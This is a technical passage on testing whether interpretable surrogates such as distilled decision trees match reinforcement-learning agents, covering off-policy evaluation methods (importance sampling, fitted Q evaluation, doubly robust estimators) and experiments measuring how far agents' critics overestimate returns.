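Bastani and colleagues found such a failure in a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The agent lasted the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree, which also played perfectly.

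The team then tried to prove that the tree could never lose. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree divides the possible states with simple thresholds, so they could write the game and the tree as a set of linear conditions. They used Z3, a program that solves such conditions, to look for a starting position in the upper half of the box from which the ball would not safely return there within a fixed number of steps. Z3 found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

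This is consistent with the perfect test scores, since 50 wins out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and the failure may be much rarer. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a rule for the problem region at the top of the tree or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved within five seconds that the tree never loses from the starting positions covered by the proof.

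The original network did not fail from the position that Z3 found, although the team could not rule out failures from other positions. The tree had therefore introduced a weakness there that the agent did not have. Someone reading the tree to learn about the agent would wrongly conclude that the agent's paddle wavers near the edge. Comparing the agent's and the tree's actions in that region would expose the difference, which the average return did not reveal.

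### When running is too costly or unsafe

All these checks need an environment in which the agent and surrogate can act, and the finer-grained ones require running it many times. The network-repair study estimated that valuing every action in 30 recorded runs would take 114,520 resumed episodes and about 6,000 GPU hours. For each episode, the simulator had to rebuild the network, reintroduce its faults and repeat every earlier action, because it could not jump directly to a saved state.

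Simulators can also be wrong. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, asks whether a simulated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one would. If not, a policy may succeed in simulation but fail on the real robot. When the agent and surrogate take similar paths, some of the simulator's error affects both and cancels in the comparison. It will not cancel if the surrogate strays into situations the simulator models badly.

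Actually running the policies avoids this problem but may put people or equipment at risk. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in *StateMask* that forcing random actions may be impossible where safety is critical, and their survey lists healthcare, driving and industrial control as areas where any new interaction can be expensive or dangerous. A hospital cannot give patients a treatment its doctors consider worse just to find out whether a surrogate's loss is real, but it does have records of earlier patients' treatments and outcomes.

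## Estimating the surrogate's return from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. It lets a tester score a surrogate without running it, given a log of states, actions and rewards. The policy that produced the log is called the *logging policy*. It may be the agent itself, an earlier version of the agent, or people such as doctors.

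At the delivery robot's junction, the true values are 6 for going left, 0 for waiting and 9 for going right. Suppose a log contains ten episodes from this junction, each ending after one decision. The logging policy chose left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and never waited. It went left eight times, with a mean reward of 6, and right twice, with a mean reward of 9.

### Importance sampling

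Importance sampling reweights the logged episodes so that they resemble a sample of the surrogate's own behaviour. An episode's weight is the probability that the surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ takes the logged action, divided by the probability that the logging policy $\mu$ took it. The estimate is the average of the weighted returns $G_i$ over all $n$ episodes:

$$w_i = \frac{\hat{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad \hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

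For a surrogate that always goes right, the eight left episodes each have a weight of 0 and the two right episodes each have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The rewards from the right episodes add up to 18, so the estimate is 5 × 18 / 10 = 9, which is correct. For a surrogate that always goes left, the eight left episodes each have a weight of 1.25, which gives an estimate of 6. This calculation, which uses no value estimates, shows that going right gains 3 points over going left, whereas the robot's own critic scores it as a loss of 2.

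The method is right on average because the logging probability cancels. In a one-step episode:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\,Q(s,a) = \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The cancellation fails for any action that the surrogate takes and the logging policy never does. Importance sampling therefore requires *coverage*, meaning that the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the surrogate would choose, in every state the surrogate would reach. A surrogate that always waits violates this. All ten weights are zero, so the estimate is 0. Waiting happens to be worth 0, but the estimate would be 0 even if waiting earned 100. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that importance sampling always treats uncovered actions as if they earned nothing. This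 underestimates the surrogate's return when rewards are positive and overestimates it when they are mostly penalties.

Even with coverage, a single log can give a poor estimate. The estimate of 9 was exact because the log happened to contain two right episodes, the expected number. With one right episode it would have been 4.5, and with three 13.5. About one log in nine would contain none and give an estimate of 0.

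*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. If each right episode earns 9, the estimate is 9 whether the log contains one, two or three of them, and it is undefined if there are none. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this version is biased in finite samples but varies less.

### Effective sample size

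The ten episodes contain only two that bear on a surrogate that goes right. The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Two weights of 5 give 10² / 50 = 2. For the surrogate that goes left, the formula gives 8. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by finding the number of direct samples that would give an estimate with the same variance as the weighted one. Here, a direct sample is one run of the surrogate.

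The derivation of the effective sample size treats an episode's weight as unrelated to how far its return lies from the average. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the measure to a 1992 report by Kong and argues that its assumptions are unrealistic even in toy examples. The formula doesn't contain the returns, so the effective sample size would be 2 whether the two right episodes earned 9 and 9 or 0 and 18. An estimate can therefore be inaccurate even when the effective sample size is high, though a low value is still a good reason for distrust.

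Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested the measure on policies that choose which people to treat under a fixed budget. These policies are deterministic, as most surrogates are. Li simulated logging policies that favoured the evaluated policy's choices to different degrees. As the match worsened, the median effective sample size fell from 56 to 42 to 19 percent of the log. With the least random logging policies, importance sampling failed in 8, 13 and 32 percent of test conditions at these three levels of match. Changing only the randomness of the logging policy had a much smaller effect.

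This is fairly encouraging for evaluating surrogates, because they imitate the agent and so mostly choose actions common in its logs. But Li also found that the effective sample size is a weak basis for ranking several candidate policies on one log, which is what someone choosing between surrogates would want to use it for.

Computing the weights also requires the logging probabilities. When Li replaced the true probabilities with estimates, importance sampling went from failing in 6.3 percent of conditions to failing in between 37 and 63 percent. With a poor model of the probabilities, the warning sign reversed, so that a higher effective sample size went with larger errors. A tester who has access to the agent can read the probabilities from its policy, but for logs of human decisions they usually have to be estimated.

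### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance weights by training a new critic for the surrogate. This critic estimates the return from taking an action if the surrogate, not the agent, makes every later decision.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced the method under this name. It starts with an arbitrary critic $\hat{Q}_0$. For every logged step, with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it computes a target from the previous critic:

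$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_{k-1}(s', \hat{\pi}(s'))$$

It then fits a new critic $\hat{Q}_k$ to predict these targets from $s$ and $a$, and repeats the two steps many times. The final estimate is the average of $\hat{Q}_K(s_0, \hat{\pi}(s_0))$ over the starting states. The targets use the estimate for the surrogate's action, not the highest estimate as a DQN agent's do, so they don't favour overestimates in the same way.

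The same procedure can evaluate the agent if the target uses the agent's action. This is the version to use for value loss in a single state, where the agent takes over after the first action.

At the junction there is no next state, so the targets are just the rewards. The fitted critic gives 6 for left and 9 for right. It has no targets for waiting, so its estimate for that action depends entirely on the kind of model. A table of values keeps its initial value. A straight line fitted to actions numbered 1, 2 and 3, with waiting as 2, passes through 6 and 9 and gives 7.5 for waiting. A neural network would give some other number, and the log contains no evidence for choosing among these estimates.

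Le and colleagues prove a bound that separates the sources of error. With high probability, the estimate misses the true value by at most:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d + \varepsilon) + \frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\,C}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ grows as coverage gets worse, $d$ measures how badly the chosen kind of model can fit the targets, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the log grows. $C$ is the largest cost of a single step, since the paper's method is to minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards. The last term vanishes after enough rounds, but the others may remain, and the factor in front of the brackets magnifies them. At a discount factor of 0.99, this factor is about 995, so a remaining error of 0.01 inside the brackets allows an error of about 10 in the result.

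The paper also gives a simple condition that keeps $\beta$ finite. The logging policy must take every action in every state with probability above some minimum $1/M$, and no other policy may reach any state more than $L$ times as often as it appears in the log. Then $\beta$ is at most $LM$. No value of $M$ works at the junction, because the logging policy never waits there.

Coverage alone does not guarantee that the repeated fitting converges. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) explains why the fitting can diverge even when the model can represent the true values. A small example with two states and no rewards shows how. The surrogate moves from the first state to the second and stays there, so both true values are 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and estimates $\theta$ for the first state and $2\theta$ for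 the second, so it is exactly right when $\theta = 0$.

Suppose half the logged steps start in each state, and every step uses the surrogate's action. At a discount factor of 0.9, the target in both states is $0.9 \times 2\theta = 1.8\theta$. The new parameter that best fits these targets is $1.08\theta$. Any initial error therefore grows by 8 percent each round and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 rounds.

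The regression gives the first state as much weight as the second, although the surrogate spends nearly all its time in the second. Van der Laan and Kallus propose weighting each logged step by how often the surrogate would be in that situation, relative to how often the situation appears in the log. If this reduces the first state's share of the weight to 10 percent, each round multiplies the error by 0.92, so the error shrinks toward zero. However, the tester has to estimate these ratios, and weighting cannot make up for situations missing from the log.

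### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a critic's estimate and corrects it with weighted rewards. For one-step episodes the formula is:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{Q}(s_i, \hat{\pi}(s_i)) + w_i\left(G_i - \hat{Q}(s_i, a_i)\right)\right]$$

The term in round brackets is the critic's error on a logged action. Suppose the tester uses the robot's own faulty critic, which assigns 10 to left, 9.5 to waiting and 8 to right. The estimate for the surrogate that goes right then starts at 8. The two right episodes earned 1 more than that on average, so the correction is 5 × 2 / 10 = 1 and the estimate is 9. With one right episode it would be 8.5, and with three it would be 9.5. Both are much closer to the truth than the 4.5 and 13.5 from plain importance sampling.

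For the surrogate that waits, every weight is zero, so the estimator corrects nothing and returns 9.5, the agent's own value estimate for waiting. A doubly robust estimator that uses the agent's critic is therefore as circular as self-estimated value loss wherever the log lacks coverage.

| Estimator | Always right (true value 9) | Always wait (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 9 | 0, whatever waiting is worth |
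| Weighted importance sampling | 9 | No answer |
| Fitted Q evaluation, straight line | 9 | 7.5 |
| Doubly robust, robot's own critic | 9 | 9.5 |

Jiang and Li extend the formula to longer episodes by applying the correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{Q}(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t)) + w_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight for step $t$ alone. The estimate is right on average if either the logging probabilities or the critic is correct, which is why the method is called "doubly" robust. An accurate critic reduces the variance from the logging policy's choice of actions, but not the variance from random rewards and transitions.

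These guarantees require that neither the critic nor the surrogate depends on the episodes the estimator uses. Distillation can easily break this requirement. Suppose the ten junction episodes took place at different times of day, and a surrogate tree uses the time to reproduce all ten logged actions. Every episode then has a positive weight, and importance sampling gives (8 × 1.25 × 6 + 2 × 5 × 9) / 10 = 15, which is more than any action at the junction is worth.

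Li found that holding back data only for the critic made the bias worse. Fitting the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent. However, this estimates how well the fitting procedure does, not how well the one policy fitted to all the data does. Someone who wants to evaluate a particular tree should keep some episodes out of its training.

### How the error grows with the length of an episode

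An episode's weight is the product of its per-step weights. If the surrogate is deterministic, this product is zero unless the surrogate would have taken every logged action. If it matches the logged action 90 percent of the time, independently at each step, about 12 percent of 20-step episodes and practically no 200-step episodes keep a nonzero weight. *Per-decision* importance sampling discards less data because it weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point.

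*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) writes out every weight in a log of twelve four-step episodes about when to replace an engine. At each step, the logging policy keeps or replaces the engine with equal probability. The evaluated policy keeps engines with low mileage and replaces those with high mileage. Only one episode matches the evaluated policy at every step. It has a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and a return of 2.224. Importance sampling gives an estimate of 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97, although the true value is 2.05. Weighted importance sampling gives 2.224, the return of the one matching episode. With ten-step episodes, weighted importance sampling gave no estimate for 21 of 40 simulated logs.

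The survey's main simulation examines how the error changes as episodes get longer. In each period, a programme decides whether to give a family an additional home visit, and the family's functioning has five levels. The logging policy makes a visit with a probability between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the level. The evaluated policy visits 90 percent of the time at the two lowest levels and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Rawat calculated the exact variance of an episode's weight, which is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64, growing by a factor of about 1.43 with each step. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which cannot be right. Episodes with enormous weights are so rare that the simulation missed them, and a tester who checks only the weights in a log could miss them too.

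The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error with 500 logged episodes of 64 steps.

| Method | Error as a share of the true return |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 285% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 206% |
| Doubly robust | 124% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 29% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 21% |
| Weighting by how often each state occurs | 13% |
| Fitted model, no weights | 3% |

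The second-to-last method replaces the long product of weights with a ratio for each state, whose variance was only 6.3 at 64 steps. It works if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next.

The fitted model succeeded in large part because the environment has only five states and two actions, so a table can represent it exactly. With such a table, the model and fitted Q evaluation amount to the same calculation. But in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) measured larger errors for fitted Q evaluation than for per-decision or doubly robust estimates on three simulated robots.

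Rawat also tested the estimates with wrong inputs, using 500 episodes of 16 steps. A wrong model gave the direct estimate a bias of 0.38. With the same wrong model, the doubly robust estimate had no detectable bias, as expected from theory, but its typical error was 0.78, compared with 0.41 for the direct estimate. Wrong logging probabilities caused much larger errors, raising the typical error of the doubly robust estimate to 6.4 even with a correct model, and that of per-decision importance sampling to 87.

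### Treatment policies and hospital records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show these problems in real data. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The team trained a policy on 80 percent of the patients, evaluated it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

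A test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy would have given. The team calls this count the effective sample size, though the usual formula would give 25 only if the weights were equal, and less otherwise. Even a deterministic policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The 25 were also atypical, because they stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals on average, compared with 13 for patients in general.

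With so few matches, the unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted estimates were plausible, but one made never treating anyone look like a good policy. The only patients who match that policy are those whom doctors left untreated, mostly because they were less ill, and their good survival raised the policy's estimate. A model fitted to the records gave estimates with much less variance, but they were far too high. Its estimate for the learned policy corresponded to no deaths in a group where 21 percent of patients died. The weighted doubly robust estimate used that model and had some of the same upward bias.

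A simpler check also failed. Earlier studies had plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, but Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for random treatment and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, whatever the policy recommends. Similarly, an agent may earn more in the states where it agrees with a surrogate just because those states are easy, so the higher return proves little about the surrogate.

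The team recommends inspecting the weights every time and evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do. It also suggests evaluating policies that allow several actions in each state, because more of the records then match. This last suggestion causes a problem for explanations, because if a tester softens a decision tree to choose among several actions, the estimate applies to the softened tree and not to the one people read.

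An agent's logs can be more complete than hospital records, because an agent acts only on its inputs and a log can store all of them. Doctors may act on something they see at the bedside but never write down, and this can distort any of the three kinds of estimate.

### Logs from an agent that never varies its action

A trained DQN agent usually takes the same action every time it is in a given state. Its logs therefore contain no evidence about the surrogate's choices where they differ from the agent's. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats this as a harder problem than ordinary gaps in coverage, where the logging policy still varies some of its choices.

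Suppose the robot vacuum always cleans, while its surrogate charges first when the battery is low. The battery runs low in 20 of 100 logged episodes. The vacuum's return averages −0.35 in those 20 and is 1 in each of the other 80, so its mean return is 0.73. The surrogate's return would be 0.9 in the low-battery episodes, for a true mean of 0.98. Because the log never shows the vacuum charging first, those 20 episodes get a weight of zero. Importance sampling therefore gives 0.80, and weighted importance sampling gives 1.00, which is the vacuum's own mean return in the other 80 episodes. A surrogate that always let a low battery run out in the hallway would get the same two scores.

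The other methods fill the gap with a guess. At the first step where the surrogate and the agent disagree, the doubly robust formula stops and uses the critic's value estimate for the surrogate's action. The vacuum's critic values charging at 0.9, which happens to be correct, but we can't confirm this from the log, which only lets us test the critic's estimate for cleaning, the action the vacuum chose.

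More episodes of the same kind don't supply the missing variation, so it has to come from somewhere else. Tanaka and colleagues get it from website users, who click on different items even when the system always shows the same ranked list. These clicks are enough for an unbiased estimate if every item that could be clicked under the new ranking has some chance of being clicked under the old one, and if what a person does after clicking doesn't depend on the other items. A robot's log rarely has such a source of variation. Atari games that randomly repeat the previous action do have one, but it provides evidence only about repeating an action.

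Records from training may contain exploratory actions. If an agent with four actions explores 5 percent of the time and picks among all four at random, each action it doesn't prefer has a probability of 1.25 percent. One such action gives an episode a weight of 80, and two give it 6,400.

The alternative is to randomize while collecting the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that, when nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated, choosing all actions with equal probability minimizes the worst-case error of importance sampling. It also notes that this means taking many undesirable actions. A tester who has the surrogate can do better by randomizing only between the surrogate's action and the agent's, and only in states where they differ. If the agent takes the surrogate's action one time in ten in those states, one disagreement has a weight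 of 10 and three in one episode have a combined weight of 1,000, so this works best for surrogates that seldom disagree with the agent. Randomizing this way also brings back some of the risk of running the surrogate.

Randomized data can also leave the estimate uncertain. Rawat describes HeartSteps, a trial in which a phone suggested physical activity with a probability of 0.6 at five moments a day for 42 days. An analysis of 37 participants compared sending suggestions only when people were at home or work with sending none. The estimated benefit was about 55 extra steps in the half hour after each decision, but the confidence interval included zero.

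## Experiments comparing agents' estimates with actual returns

A critic's estimates are predictions, so researchers can test them by running the agent and adding up its rewards. They have done this for about a decade, mostly to train better agents, and have usually found the estimates too high.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Picking the highest estimate favours overrated actions, even when one action is better than the others. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between route A, worth 6 points, and route B, worth 5. The critic's estimate for each route is either 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal chance, so each estimate is right on average. These errors give four equally likely cases, and in each one the robot takes the route with the higher estimate.

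| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Route taken | Estimate for that route | True value of that route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | A | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | A | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | B | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | A | 5 | 6 |
| Average | | | 6.25 | 5.75 |

The estimate for the route taken is half a point too high on average. This is called *maximization bias*.

The Double Q-learning algorithm counters this overestimation by keeping two sets of estimates with separate errors, using one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it. In the example, the second set's estimate for the chosen route would average 5.75, exactly what the robot earns. But Q-learning is meant to learn the value of the best action, which is 6, so for that purpose 5.75 is too low.

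These shortfalls can build up when training uses one estimate to compute another. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) used a grid of nine squares in which each step earns either −12 or 10 at random and the goal earns 5. The best policy is worth about 0.36 from the starting square. Q-learning's estimate was about 15, and Double Q-learning's was about −7.

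### Atari agents

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved theorems about this bias and also measured how far DQN agents overestimate in practice. They averaged each agent's value estimates over evaluation runs of 125,000 steps, then compared them with the discounted returns the trained agent collected from the states it visited. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games tested, even though the games were deterministic, which should have made accurate estimates easier to learn.

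In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew enormously during training, and scores fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, the agent overestimated slightly but still played optimally.

The team's remedy, Double DQN, adapts Double Q-learning. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to stabilize training. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy evaluates it. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 percent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

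*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN's older copy was recently the current network, so the two share many of their errors. The method proposed in the paper instead trains two value functions, each using the other's evaluations. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved the score in 47.

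When the team separated the two functions further by giving each its own network, the estimates fell, often below the actual returns, and the agents' advantage over Double DQN shrank from 31 to 23 percent. Training the networks on separate data as well lowered the estimates again but made the agents play badly. Accurate estimates and good play are therefore partly independent, and a high score is weak evidence that an agent's critic is accurate.

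Both teams compared estimates with returns along the agent's own path. They did not test the estimates for actions the agent did not choose, although value losses also depend on those estimates.

### Ten control tasks and 256 policies per task

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison for agents that learn only from logged data. Engineers who train many such agents with different settings need to pick the best one, preferably without running them all. An obvious shortcut is to pick the agent whose critic gives the highest value to the starting states.

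The team tested this shortcut on ten simulated tasks. Some were standard control problems, some involved a robot arm handling objects, and the hardest required a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom to get through corridors and over gaps using only its own camera. For each task, they trained 256 policies with three methods, varying the network size, learning rate and length of training. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value.

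All three methods update their critics in the same way, so the main difference between them is how the policy uses the critic.

| Training method | Policies per task | How the policy learns | Overestimation by its own critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 64 | Copies the logged actions | Least |
| Critic regularized regression (CRR) | 128 | Copies the logged actions, favouring those the critic rates highly | Intermediate |
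| D4PG | 64 | Seeks the actions the critic rates highest | Most |

The agents' critics overestimated returns on all ten tasks. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest critic estimates but the lowest actual returns, so an engineer who relied on the critics would have picked a policy from the wrong method.

Maximization bias can't fully explain the overestimation, because behaviour cloning doesn't use its critic to learn its policy, yet its critics still overestimated returns somewhat. But the error was larger when the policy was trained more strongly to maximize the critic's estimates, as one would expect if D4PG was finding actions that its critic overrated.

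Paine and colleagues then discarded the agents' critics and trained new ones by fitted Q evaluation, which holds the policy fixed. They used the same data and the same kind of update. Overestimation fell substantially for every method and task. A likely reason is that a fixed policy cannot move towards the new critic's errors. But the new critics still greatly overestimated D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks, probably because many of those policies' actions had no close match in the data.

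The new critics also ranked the policies better. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The rank correlation between estimated and actual value was above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained by behaviour cloning or CRR, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. With behaviour cloning and CRR, an engineer who ran only the five policies with the highest estimates and kept the best would often have found one almost as good as the best of all those trained by the same method.

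This is good evidence that fitted evaluation can rank policies that stay close to the data. The evidence comes only from simulation, and the team did not study how much data the method needs. Fitted evaluation also has its own settings, which the team had no general way to choose without running the policies, although the number of training steps made little difference.

A surrogate that only copies the agent's logged actions resembles behaviour cloning, so it should be among the easier policies to evaluate from the agent's logs. A surrogate trained only to maximize the critic's estimates resembles D4PG. Dispoto and colleagues combine the two aims, which makes their surrogate closer to CRR.

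### Fitted evaluation for robot arms

The most recent results are even more accurate. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, applied fitted Q evaluation to robot arms that act on camera images and written instructions. Their critic uses a vision network already trained on other images. A second network classifies each logged attempt as a success or failure from its last image, which supplies the reward when none was recorded.

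They compared this with three *world models*, networks that generate video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action. The policy acts inside the generated video, and another network judges whether it succeeded. The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Each suite's data consisted of 500 human demonstrations and 250 attempts by partly trained policies. The table gives each method's error as a share of the actual return, using the best world model for each suite.

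| LIBERO suite | Step limit | Best world model | RoboFQE | RoboFQE, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 8.4% | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Object | 280 | 7.6% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Goal | 300 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 23.1% |
| Long | 520 | 54.4% | 5.63% | 30.9% |

World models do worst on the longest suite, probably because each generated image builds on earlier ones and errors accumulate. Fitted evaluation generates no images, but it depends heavily on the vision network. When that network was trained from scratch on the robot data, the error on the longest suite rose to 32.1 percent.

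Results elsewhere were less decisive. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the tested policy completed 4.32 tasks on average. RoboFQE estimated 3.61, and the best world model estimated 1.59. On a real robot arm stacking blocks, RoboFQE's error was 7.5 percent and the best world model's was 10.3 percent, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was better.

Deng and colleagues also report two conditions under which their method fails. One is a lack of failures in the training data. When the critic is trained only on the human demonstrations, which mostly succeed, its errors are roughly five to ten times as large (last column of the table). If nearly every logged attempt succeeds, the critic has almost no evidence of what leads to failure, and its estimates drift upwards. Part of the increase in error may come from having a third less data.

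The logs of a very good agent have the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues' Pong agent won every game 21–0, so its logs would contain no lost points. A critic fitted to them could not learn how much missing the ball lowers the return, which a tester would need to know to judge a surrogate that sometimes misses.

The other condition is a policy unlike those in the data. The team took three trained policies per suite and added one that acted at random and never succeeded. Fitted evaluation gave the random policy a positive value on every task. In the Object and Goal suites, these values ranged from about 0.36 to 0.55, although the trained policies' actual returns averaged only 0.15 in Object and 0.26 in Goal.

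| LIBERO suite | Correlation with actual return, trained policies only | Correlation with the random policy added |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Object | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Long | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Each ranking includes too few policies for the exact correlations to mean much, but the inflated estimates are a serious problem for testing surrogates. A surrogate that copies the agent badly will take actions that are not in the agent's log, and fitted evaluation may give it a higher estimated return than a good copy. Checking action agreement first would help, since the estimated return of a surrogate that seldom matches the logged actions deserves little trust.

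### From whole policies to differences between actions

All of these experiments test estimates of the value of a whole policy or of the actions an agent took. Self-estimated value loss depends only on differences between actions, so the experiments can make it seem more or less accurate than it is. A critic that overrated every action by the same amount would do badly in Paine and colleagues' comparison, even though its value losses would be exact. Van Hasselt and colleagues' test has the opposite problem, because a critic could pass it by being right about the actions the agent takes while being wrong about all the others, which would make its value losses wrong too.

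Few studies measure errors in the differences directly. The most thorough is *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026). Eight simulated agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire and share one reward. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions. The simulator can return to any saved moment and replay it with a different action but the same random events, so luck in how the fire spreads affects all the actions alike.

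The critics in this study estimate the team's return for each action an agent could take. An action's *credit* is its value minus the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. Moghaddasi compared the credit from four trained critics with the credit measured by replaying every action 16 times to the end of the episode.

The critics' predictions explained 91 to 95 percent of the variation in the team's return, but their credits for actions were far too large. Giving every action a credit of zero would have produced an error 9 to 16 times smaller, or 20 to 42 times smaller at earlier moments in the episode, where 64 replays per action gave a more precise reference.

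These results are compatible because returns vary much more between moments than between actions. For one of the critics, the typical error in the predicted return was about 80 times the typical size of a measured credit. An error that size barely affects the fit to returns but can hide the differences between actions.

Many of the differences between the critics' values were spurious. Each critic was tested in 64 cases, one for each agent at each of eight moments. In 19 to 47 of these cases, depending on the critic, all 20 actions led to exactly the same return in every replay, yet the critic gave them different values. A value loss based on such a critic would penalize a surrogate for choices that made no difference in those replays. The robot vacuum's critic has the opposite fault of understating an important difference.

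The critics also ranked the 20 actions in almost the same order for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these have different abilities. Untrained critics did the same, so training had not taught the critics to distinguish between types of agent. Moghaddasi could not determine whether the order was right, because the results were too noisy even with 256 replays per action, which he ran for one critic.

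Part of the cause is that, at each moment, these critics are trained only on the return that followed the action taken, with no data on the other 19 actions. Moghaddasi proves that if the model is flexible enough, fitting those returns leaves the values of the other actions completely undetermined. A real network estimates those values by generalizing from other moments, and this experiment suggests that the estimates can be poor.

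The exact ratios are not a reliable guide to other agents. The study covers one kind of critic in one team task, and it includes only four of the eight training runs, because the policies in the other four had stopped learning. A DQN agent, for example, chooses actions by its estimates, so during training it would at least try an action it overrated.

### Critics that compare actions for language models

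Tests on language models have given mixed results. In *VinePPO*, the critic's value estimates explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in returns. But when used to pick the best of five possible next steps in a mathematical solution, they did little better than chance for most of training. Averaging returns over sampled continuations identified the best step with high accuracy, so the steps did differ in value.

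Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested a critic on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At random points, they carried out each of several candidate actions in a copy of the game and let the agent play on from there three times. The critic estimated the chance of success from the state each action led to. It correctly ordered 57 percent of the 195 pairs of actions with different success rates.

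The critic was right more often when its two estimates were further apart. It was right 53 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, for the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps, and 71 percent of the time for the quarter with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly.

The 57 percent probably understates the critic's accuracy, because three continuations per action give only a noisy estimate of its success rate. Suppose one action succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. When three runs of each produce different numbers of successes, the better action has more successes only 63 percent of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong in more than a third of such pairs.

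Using the critic to compare actions also improved the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded in 70.4 percent of games when it proposed four actions at each step and took the one whose next state had the highest critic estimate, against 56.9 percent when it took the action it had proposed most often. The agent does not normally choose actions by its critic's estimates, so the critic could contain information that the agent's actions did not reflect. For such an agent, a negative value loss may mean that the surrogate really has found a better action.

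These results suggest that large value losses deserve more trust than small ones. Small losses may be typical, since the median gap between the critic's two estimates was 0.008, less than one percentage point of success. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that combine a critic's score with measured results. If the true difference in value between two actions is at most twice the bound on the critic's bias, the critic can rank them in the wrong order, and collecting more results does not fix this.

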